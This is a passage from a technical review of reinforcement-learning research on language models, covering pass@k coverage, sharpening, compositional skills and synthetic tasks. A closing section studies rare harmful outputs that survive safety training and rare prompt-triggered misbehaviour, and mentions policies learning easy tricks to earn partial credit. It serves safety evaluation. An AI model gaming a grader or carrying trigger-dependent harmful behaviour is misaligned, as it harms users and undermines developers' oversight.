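| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
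| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (maths only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in n attempts on average, n responses will include a success about 63% of the time, so two identical models would get different results on that problem almost half the time. But chance would produce gains as often as losses, so it doesn't explain why every model had more losses.

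The imbalance looks smaller when losses are measured as a share of the problems the base model had solved, and gains as a share of those it hadn't. The second ProRL model's base had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 problems, so three times as many could be lost as gained. After training, the model failed on 6.8% of the problems its base had solved and solved 5.7% of the others. For OLMo-2, both rates are about 12%. Coverage still shrank overall for both models.

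Wu and colleagues also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO training. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 70% to 73% partway through, then fell to 67% by the end. On a set of olympiad problems, it fell from 88% to 80%.

Another experiment compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with each method. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of problems in a single attempt and the fine-tuned model solved 36%. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 67%, the base model 63% and the DAPO model 55%. Across six maths benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning caused no net loss on any, while DAPO caused a net loss on four. The same base model could therefore gain coverage from data it had not written, which agrees with the result for distillation.

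### ProRL's longer training

The ProRL models come from the most direct attempt to show that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen the base model. As Wu and colleagues describe the argument, sharpening occurs in specialised domains that the base model has already learned well, and reinforcement learning can add a lot in other domains.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained the series. The team started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it had already learned from a stronger model. They then trained it with GRPO on about 136,000 maths, coding, science, puzzle and instruction-following problems, in eight successive runs that took around 16,000 GPU-hours. When progress stalled or scores fell, they reset the reference model and restarted the optimiser.

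Replacing the reference model and restarting the optimiser rescued the first run, whose coding scores had suddenly dropped. The second run kept the same settings and continued to improve, although it's hard to separate the effects of the two changes. Some later resets also came with changes to the data or the reward.

In *Scaling Up RL*, average scores rose after training by 14.7 points in maths, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from formatting, because the base model had put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets and so scored badly even on simple arithmetic. The trained model often made little progress on several harder kinds of puzzle, which the paper attributes to missing skills or background knowledge. It suggests that more fine-tuning data might help. The paper gives no pass@k curves, so its own results don't show whether the model's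 coverage grew.

The counts from Wu and colleagues support part of the ProRL case. Of the 48 problems that the second model gained, 39 were outside maths. The first version stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts tested on three puzzle types, including one form of graph colouring. On another graph-colouring task, it solved 96% of problems in one attempt, compared with the base model's 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% of problems in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model solved 30% and the base model 40%.

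Longer training with resets therefore extended coverage on some tasks but not overall. Most of the improvement came from more reliably solving problems the base model could already solve.

### Reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for sharpening. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints during training, and applied GRPO directly to them. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 also rose.

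When they did supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the training questions and had little left to discover. If so, this sharpening comes from the usual order of training rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The result has limits. Before 10 billion tokens of pretraining, success depended on the random seed, and Bansal and colleagues report the favourable runs. In an unfavourable run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, pass@1 barely improved and pass@32 fell. They also gave the pretrained checkpoints, but not the trained models, eight worked examples in the prompt because the pretrained checkpoints couldn't reliably follow the question format.

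On MATH, a harder benchmark, reinforcement learning alone did worse than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Ten billion extra tokens of mostly mathematical pretraining data narrowed the gap. A model with four times as many parameters started with higher scores but did not gain more from the training. So even where training expanded coverage, how much it expanded depended heavily on what the base model had learned.

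The biggest limitation is that sampling stopped at k = 32. Most of the maths models in Yue and colleagues' study had also gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their curves still crossed, often at a k above 32. So skipping supervised fine-tuning isn't enough to prevent sharpening.

### Qwen3-4B on 120 competition problems

Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of k in pass@k can matter. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by GRPO without supervised fine-tuning, then tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. In their main run, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. A separate run with at least 256 responses per problem gave the following percentages.

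| Responses from | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The base and trained models are level at k = 256, but if the test had stopped at k = 64, training would have appeared to clearly expand the set of problems the model can solve. The trained model's responses are also about twice as long, averaging 6,504 tokens against the base model's 3,248. The base model can therefore make about 256 attempts with the tokens the trained model uses for 128. With those numbers of attempts, the base model solves 61.6% of the problems and the trained model solves 57.1%.

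The last row comes from an experiment that combined the two models. At each step, both models predicted the next token from the same text. When their most likely tokens differed, the combined system used the trained model's token, and otherwise it sampled from the base model. It used the trained model's token at only about 4% of positions, but recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. The later tokens mattered more and were hard to imitate with a rule. In a sample of successful responses, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model often wrote "Wait" when checking its work, but making the base model write it at set points cut its accuracy to 4.5%.

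A few token choices can affect thousands of later tokens, so training can greatly change the results while leaving most of the model's predictions the same.

The combined system beat the trained model at k = 256 by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. It beat the base model by 5.9 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues show that a system can benefit from the trained model's token choices without all of its loss of variety, but they do not claim that training created new reasoning paths. The method takes a lot of compute, since both models have to run for every token.

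### Power sampling and the two meanings of sharpening

If training only sharpens the base model, a better way of sampling might achieve the same thing with no training. Karan and Du (2025) proposed power sampling, which draws each response with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

With α at 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model starts with X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, and that X has ten equally likely continuations while Y has only one. A temperature of 0.25 raises X's share to 84%. Power sampling chooses Y 99.5% of the time, because the single response that begins with Y has a probability of 40%, while each of the ten that begin with X has a probability of 6%.

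Nobody can calculate these probabilities for every possible response, so the method approximates them by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft and accepting or rejecting the changes. Karan and Du reported results close to GRPO's on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues tested three pairs of models on the same benchmark and found a smaller benefit, between 18% and 27% of the gain from training.

On the AIME problems, the method brought almost no improvement. The full method scored 10.0% on the 2022 to 2024 exams, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 2025 exam it scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for always taking the most likely token. A variant that made changes only at selected positions scored 9.8% across all 120 problems. The approximation may be partly responsible, because the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

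This result rules out one version of the sharpening explanation, in which training only makes likely responses more likely. Reinforcement learning uses a grader, so it can favour a correct response that is less common than the wrong ones, whereas power sampling uses only the response's probability. On problems that the base model gets right 10% of the time, its most likely answer will often be wrong, and power sampling then makes correct answers rarer. Training can therefore outperform power sampling while still relying on solutions that the base model occasionally produces.

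### Lost entropy and uninformative rewards

Cui and colleagues (2025), cited by Wu and colleagues, reported that a policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads its probability) falls sharply early in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* describes the same fall with plain GRPO. A higher sampling temperature only delayed the fall, while a small KL penalty or a looser upper clipping limit made it smaller.

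The fall in entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. A policy with low entropy produces fewer alternatives, but when Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' sampling temperature until their entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly and was still lower than the base model's.

A model's wording can become more varied while its answers become less varied. In the first ProRL model, the average entropy of each token choice rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Accuracy also rose, from 54.5% to 65.4%, and answers to a question with one correct solution are bound to become less varied as more of them are right. Falling answer entropy is therefore a problem only if the model also loses correct answers to problems it rarely solves.

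Shao and colleagues (2025) found that training can improve a model even when its rewards are noisy or spurious. A reward unrelated to correctness can't identify a new solution, so any improvement it produces must come from something the model could already do, such as a useful habit that training happens to make more common. A rise in pass@1 therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from the grader. The finding doesn't show that accurate rewards work only in this way.

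### How far pass@k can be trusted

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. They also removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the pass@k curves kept a similar shape.

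These checks suggest that luck isn't the main reason for the crossing, but the AIME samples are tiny and hard to judge. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then uses 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel and the final answer is correct.

Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning on final answers also encourages correct reasoning. If so, counting only correct answers would miss part of the improvement, since a lucky guess counts as much as a sound proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare grading errors could affect their counts when they draw thousands of responses. Programming is a better test in this respect because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The curves for code also crossed.

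The sampling settings also affect the comparison. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling at 0.95, so when a model's most likely token has a probability of 0.96, no other token can be sampled. This happens more often in a model that training has made more confident, so the sampler causes part of the measured loss. They also compared the models at matched entropy, which partly answers this objection. Zhang and colleagues tried their trained model at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8 as well, and neither gave a higher pass@256 than 0.6.

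Small test sets make pass@k unreliable at the largest k. Yue and colleagues drew only as many responses per problem as their largest k, so the last point on each curve depends on whether a single batch happened to contain a correct response. On a 30-problem AIME exam, one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its finding that training only sharpens "decisive", but the finding rests on a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, which is the change one problem in 30 would produce.

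Easy benchmarks also create a bias. In the comparison of supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, the base model solved all 40 problems from the AMC, another school competition, within 256 attempts. Training could not increase the number solved, and it reduced it by three. A fair test of whether training expands the set of problems a model can solve needs problems that the base model seldom or never solves at the largest k.

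Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Bansal and colleagues leave frontier scale to future work. The results of frontier systems in 2026 can't fill the gap by themselves, because when a trained system solves a very hard problem, its base model might have solved it once in 1,000 attempts or never in a million. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the base model's pass@k.

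## When training produces solutions the base model was never seen to give

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what data a model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell on public benchmarks whether an ability is new or sampling had simply missed it. Several groups have therefore invented tasks that a model is very unlikely to have seen in training, and sampled many of its responses before starting reinforcement learning. In some of these experiments, a model that had failed every attempt went on to solve nearly every problem, while in others a model learned nothing even though it already had every skill it needed.

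GRPO with a pass-or-fail grader can't learn from a prompt until some response to it succeeds. If the trained model gives solutions that nobody saw the base model give, something must have made them likely enough to sample before the grader could reward them. Either the grader gave credit for something short of success, or training on other prompts changed the parameters that all prompts share.

### How a solution becomes likely before it earns a reward

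Partial credit rewards parts of a solution, which the policy samples more often than the whole. Suppose a correct program needs three features, and the policy includes each of them independently with probability 0.02. All three appear together once in 125,000 programs, so a pass-or-fail grader would almost never give a reward. A grader that gives a third of a point for each feature would give rewards far more often, because a group of 16 programs has a 28% chance of including at least one with any particular feature. If training raises each feature's probability to one half, one program in eight will have all three.

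This example favours partial credit because each feature raises the score by itself and none interferes with the others. If the features only affect the score when all three are present, partial credit provides no more signal than a pass-or-fail grade. If an easy trick also scores a third of a point, the policy may learn the trick instead.

Shared parameters can have a similar effect without any change to the reward. Suppose a model applies any single function correctly 90% of the time, but uses the result of one function as the input to the next only 1% of the time. It solves a two-function problem in 0.8% of attempts, which is often enough to learn from. A four-function problem requires three of these links, so the model solves it about once in 1.5 million attempts. If training on two-function problems raises the chance of making each link to 90%, the model will solve 48% of four-function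 problems without having trained on any.

### DELTA's factory puzzles

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, introduced DELTA, a collection of artificial programming tasks. Their main experiment uses Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each one carries. The team turned the game into a small text language. One kind of component removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and another adds a colour at the back. The language and the puzzles were new, so the model couldn't have seen solutions in pretraining. In the family of puzzles they studied most, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

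The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 tries. If it had 128 tries on each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, which is still compatible with a success rate as high as one in 4,300. Each training step sampled 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 programs in total, so even at that rate five steps in six would have contained no success.

| Reward used in GRPO | Result |
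|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Improved for about 100 steps, then levelled off with under 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Share of tests passed as a warm-up, then 1 or 0 | Under 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The warm-up ranked incorrect programs using information that the developers had put into the test cases, and never showed the model a correct program. A factory that sorts some robots correctly scores higher than one that sorts none, so groups in which every program failed could still change the policy. By the end of the warm-up, complete solutions were still very rare, but the policy was close enough to them for the pass-or-fail reward to start working.

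Sun and colleagues don't fully explain why the per-test reward stalled when they used it alone, but a possible reason is how GRPO compares responses. If one program in a group passes every test, eight pass 90% of them, and seven pass half, the per-test reward gives the complete solution an advantage of 1.31 and each near miss 0.82. Together, the near misses have five times as much weight as the solution. With the pass-or-fail reward, only the complete solution gets a positive advantage. Partial credit helps training reach programs that are nearly right, but then keeps rewarding them.

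Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for a neural network's abrupt generalisation after long training, and describe it as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. They may be right, but sampling alone could produce a similar curve. At a success rate of 0.01%, about one group of 16 in 600 contains a success. At 1%, about one in seven does, and at 10%, about four in five do. Even if each group containing a success improved the policy by the same amount, progress would be very slow at first and then very fast.

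The warm-up didn't work on every family of puzzles. On a harder one called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, while the share of programs that passed every test stayed at zero. Apparently, either the number of tests passed was a poor guide to a complete solution there, or the model was too weak to learn from it.

Sun and colleagues also found that practice on other puzzles could replace the warm-up. They trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on the target family. In one intermediate family, the model had to build factories that recognise repeating colour patterns. In the other, it had to treat the colours as binary digits and accept numbers above a threshold. Only the model that had practised on patterns mastered the target puzzles, which also involve finding a pattern. The two intermediate families were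 about equally difficult, so the results differed because of how much each family had in common with the target.

### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing it or removing repeated letters, and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. They then taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. The model first wrote worked answers with the function's code in the prompt. The team then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, so that from then on it had to remember what each function does.

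In the reinforcement learning stage, the model saw only the functions' names and had to predict the output. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training problems combined functions from one set and the test problems combined functions from another, so memorising particular pairs would not help on the test problems.

For comparison, the team tried rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems. This method samples responses, discards the incorrect ones, fine-tunes the model on the rest as demonstrations, and repeats the process with the updated model.

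| Training after learning the single functions | Two-function test problems | Three-function test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%. When Yuan and colleagues drew many responses per problem, the results differed from those on public maths benchmarks. On problems with one or two functions, the base model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew. On problems with five functions, a model trained on a mixture of one- and two-function problems led the base model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024.

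The types of error also changed. On three-function problems, the model's errors had mostly come from ignoring part of the problem or misunderstanding how the functions were nested. After training on two-function problems, it never ignored the nesting, and its most common error was misapplying a single function. This is what we would expect if training taught the model to link functions together without making it much better at each one.

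In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They fine-tuned a model on the basics of Countdown and then trained it with reinforcement learning on string problems only. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely. The skill of combining steps therefore carried over to a very different task, but only when the model already knew that task's basic steps.

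Rejection fine-tuning also learns from the model's own responses, so where the responses come from can't explain why it did so much worse. One difference is that it ignores incorrect responses, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found evidence that this matters. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, which let them check whether each step was valid. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved at first but then levelled off, and it took many invalid shortcuts. With reinforcement learning, the model first became more reliable at single steps, then merged several of them into longer valid steps, which it reused on other problems.

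Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model reached compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024.

Yuan and colleagues' model also produced correct solutions before reinforcement learning, though rarely. It solved about 5% of three-function problems and 1% of four-function problems, and it usually found a correct answer to two-function problems if it had enough attempts. Training therefore had complete solutions to reinforce from the beginning, and the new ability appeared on longer problems that were not included in training.

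### Training on the parts alone

The first row of that table shows that more practice on single functions barely taught the model to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same with standard data structures, such as arrays, heaps and search trees, in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Training on sequences improved performance on both single operations and sequences, while training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did not reliably help with sequences.

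The difference was largest for a task that requires working along several branches and then merging the results. All the models were nearly perfect on the individual operations, but the model that had practised only those operations soon fell to a score of almost zero on the full task as the problems grew longer.

He and colleagues give two reasons for this. Errors compound over a long sequence, and the model has to start each operation from a state it produced itself, which may look unlike anything in the single-operation prompts. Practising single operations makes each step more reliable but gives little practice at linking steps together.

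*OMEGA* (2025), a maths benchmark by some of the team behind DELTA, reports much the same result. Models trained on two separate skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both.

One of DELTA's experiments is an exception. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Each training problem had a single complication, such as gravity or a moving container. After training, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined these complications in unfamiliar ways, which it had almost never solved before training. They suggest that code is easier to combine because a programmer can add one module to another. It probably also helps that the computer runs the program, so the model doesn't have to track the ball's position through hundreds of steps.

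### Selecting a strategy and improving it

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, observed no new strategies. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. The solver must find either the result of a series of operations on a given starting number or the starting number that leads to a given result. It can work forward from the start or backward from the result, and each method is much easier on one type of problem.

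The team fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions to problems with two to five operations: one on forward solutions only, one on backward solutions only, and one on a random mixture of the two. They then trained each copy with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations. The table gives the percent accuracy on these longer problems before and after GRPO.

| Solutions taught | All problems | Start given | Result given |
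|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 → 58.3 | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 24.5 → 50.8 | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both | 47.0 → 95.7 | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

The model that could use both methods learned within about 40 steps to match each problem to the method that suits it, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy selection. The backward-only model became much better at its one method, which they call strategy improvement, but this happened more slowly and required harder problems. When they ran GRPO on problems as short as those in the fine-tuning data, the backward-only model's accuracy on long problems with the result given fell to 25.6%.

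The models that could use only one method never learned the other. The forward-only model still received rewards, because it correctly answered 10.7% of the problems that give the result. But there are only eleven possible answers, so random guessing would be right 9% of the time, and most of the model's correct answers probably contained no useful method to learn. A group of eight guesses contains a correct answer more often than not, and GRPO would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before it.

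The same paper tested composition by chaining several problems, so that the answer to one became part of the next. If the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, GRPO greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts. Without two-part chains in the data, GRPO brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

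The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest possible combinations, which their model could already solve some of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more parts and used a much smaller model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' grader would have rewarded about one random guess in eleven, whereas a random guess at the letter strings in Yuan and colleagues' task is almost never right. Yuan and colleagues also wrote their combinations as nested function calls in Python, a notation Llama had certainly seen.

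### Component skills and complete solutions

Qu tested one possible explanation: a model can know every part of a solution and still be unable to learn the whole through reinforcement learning if it never samples a complete solution. The task uses two operations on a five-digit string. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after nine. Each test problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G. The grader checks every intermediate result, so a correct final answer gets no reward if any earlier step is wrong.

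Qu fine-tuned three small models in different ways and then gave each version the same 150 updates of GRPO. Some versions learned both operations separately, and others learned only F. Some were also fine-tuned on 100 or 300 worked examples that mixed the two. The table shows pass@64, in percent, on 150 test problems before and after GRPO. The figures after GRPO are averages over three runs.

| Taught before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
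|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed examples | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, plus 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, plus 300 mixed examples | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |

In the first row, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly when asked for it alone, but only Gemma learned anything from GRPO. According to the training logs, this was because Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once, in 64 attempts at each, before GRPO began. If it solved each of the six only once, that is about one success in 21,000 responses.

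Those few successes were on the training prompts, while Gemma had solved none of the test problems. From the test results alone, a researcher would have concluded that Gemma had learned something it could not do at all before training. A test on held-out problems can therefore miss solutions that training will find, especially if training draws far more responses.

The results in the bottom row are harder to reconcile with the idea that a model must master the parts first. The models in that row failed almost every time when asked to perform G alone, but they used it correctly inside some complete solutions, and GRPO improved them considerably. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show whether measuring the separate skills helps predict the outcome once the success rate on complete solutions is known.

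Part of the explanation is true by definition, because any improvement under a pass-or-fail grader must begin with a sampled success. The experiment is more informative about what makes successes appear. Near-perfect component skills weren't enough to produce them in two of the three models, but 100 mixed examples were enough in every model that knew both operations.

This probably explains most of the conflict between Yuan and colleagues' findings and those of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues' model could sample complete two-function solutions and learned from them. Without examples of chains, Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model may have produced correct answers only by guessing. They don't report how often it produced a sound solution before GRPO, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

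It also fits DELTA, where the warm-up made it possible to sample complete solutions for one family of puzzles but not for PREPEND. It fits the bouncing-ball programs less well, because training there included no combinations. In that case, the shared parameters must have carried over both the features and the ability to combine them.

### How far beyond pretraining

Training may have to start from problems that the model sometimes solves, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) examines how far it can go from there. The researchers pretrained their own models, which let them control the experiment closely. Each model had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right,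 which rules out lucky guesses.

They then ran GRPO on problems of different lengths. On problems within the pretraining range, it raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever lengths they trained on. This matches the sharpening others found on public benchmarks. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points when they trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. The pretrained model could still solve some problems of that length within 128 attempts.

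Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20, which were not in that training run and which the pretrained model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too far beyond the pretrained model's abilities. A policy could therefore learn to solve very long problems by training on moderately long ones first, even where starting with the very long ones would fail.

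DELTA's bouncing-ball model also did worse as problems moved further from its training data. It solved 70% to 85% of new problems at the difficulty it had trained on, 50% to 75% at the next level, 15% to 50% at the level above that, and less than 10% of the hardest. It solved almost none of the problems whose starting conditions make the ball repeat the same path. Sun and colleagues think these problems need a different kind of insight, rather than a harder version of a familiar calculation.

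Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested whether a model could apply familiar arithmetic in a new setting. Their word problems can describe the same calculation in terms of, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, plus varying amounts of two-operation problems in a second setting. They then trained the models with GRPO on an equal mix of both settings, with up to 20 operations in each.

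When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve longer problems in that setting. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. The simple examples were enough because the model had already learned to handle long calculations in the first setting.

One percent is still a lot of text. If the percentages refer to tokens, it is 100 million tokens, and the model that failed at 0.1% was trained on about 10 million tokens from the second setting. A larger model with broader pretraining might need far less text from that setting, since its pretraining data would already have covered schools and teachers.

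## Rare harmful behaviour that training samples too seldom to correct

Training can't penalise a response that the policy never samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy samples bad responses less often as it improves, so training corrects them less often.

A simple case shows how much this slows training. Suppose a prompt has one acceptable response with a reward of 1 and one harmful response with a reward of 0, each with its own logit. If the harmful response has probability p, the exact gradient lowers its logit by p(1 − p) and raises the other by the same amount. With a learning rate of 1 and a small p, this gives

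$$\frac{1}{p_t} \approx \frac{1}{p_0} + 2t$$

after t steps.

| Fall in the harmful response's probability | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 450 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 4,500 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 45,000 |
| 0.001% to 0.0001% | 450,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in the failure probability p takes ten times as long as the one before, even with exact gradients, which account for every possible failure. When gradients are estimated from samples, GRPO heavily penalises a single failure in a group, but when p is small, almost all groups contain no failures.

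Zhao and colleagues saw this slowdown when they trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The experiment was small enough for them to calculate the exact total probability of all continuations containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and a similar algorithm without a critic reduced this probability quickly at first, but then hardly reduced it further.

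The RePULSe method trains a second model to produce low-scoring responses, then lowers the policy's probability of giving them. It made bad outputs much less likely, with almost the same average reward. A developer can therefore learn very little from average reward about how common the worst outputs are.

### Unlikely responses and unusual prompts

A behaviour can be rare because the model seldom produces it on any prompt, or because the prompts that trigger it are rare. Suppose one model insults the user in one response out of every million, whatever the prompt. Another model insults the user every time a prompt mentions a certain town, which one user prompt in a million does. Users would see insults equally often from both models. Sampling more rollouts in training would eventually reveal the first model's insults, but it would never reveal the second model's if no training prompt mentions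 the town.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A harmful response may therefore be too rare to sample when the request is worded as it was in training, but fairly common when a user words it differently.

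### What 100,000 clean rollouts rule out

Suppose a training run produces 100,000 rollouts and the model then answers a billion requests. The usual miss-probability formula gives the chance that the behaviour appears at least once in training.

| True rate | Chance of appearing in 100,000 rollouts | Expected occurrences in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
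| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 100 |

A behaviour with a one-in-a-million rate will probably never appear during this training run, but users will probably see it about 1,000 times in a billion uses. A billion uses is plausible, since Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day.

If a developer sees no instance of a harmful behaviour in 100,000 rollouts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence, because a behaviour that common has a 5% chance of never appearing in the sample. At that rate, it would occur about 30,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million rollouts without an instance.

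Even this limit holds only if the rollouts come from the model that users will get, the grader recognises the behaviour, and the prompts are a random sample of those that users will send. But the policy keeps changing during training, and a model's own choices also affect what it samples.

Repeated responses to the same prompt add less information about unusual prompts than responses to new prompts do. If the 100,000 rollouts are 16 responses to each of 6,250 prompts, only 6,250 prompts could mention the town in the earlier example. If none of them does, the developer can conclude only that fewer than about one in 2,000 of all prompts mention it.

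Tests before release can also miss rare behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5-series models would misbehave in use, and its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For new kinds of misaligned behaviour, it set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. A behaviour just below that threshold could occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion uses.

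### Harmful responses after thousands of samples

Angell and colleagues also measured how often rare harmful responses survive safety training. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had fine-tuned for safety. None of the requests used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training). For each request, they generated one response greedily, always choosing the most likely next token, and sampled another 10,000 at temperature 1. An automatic judge decided which responses were harmful.

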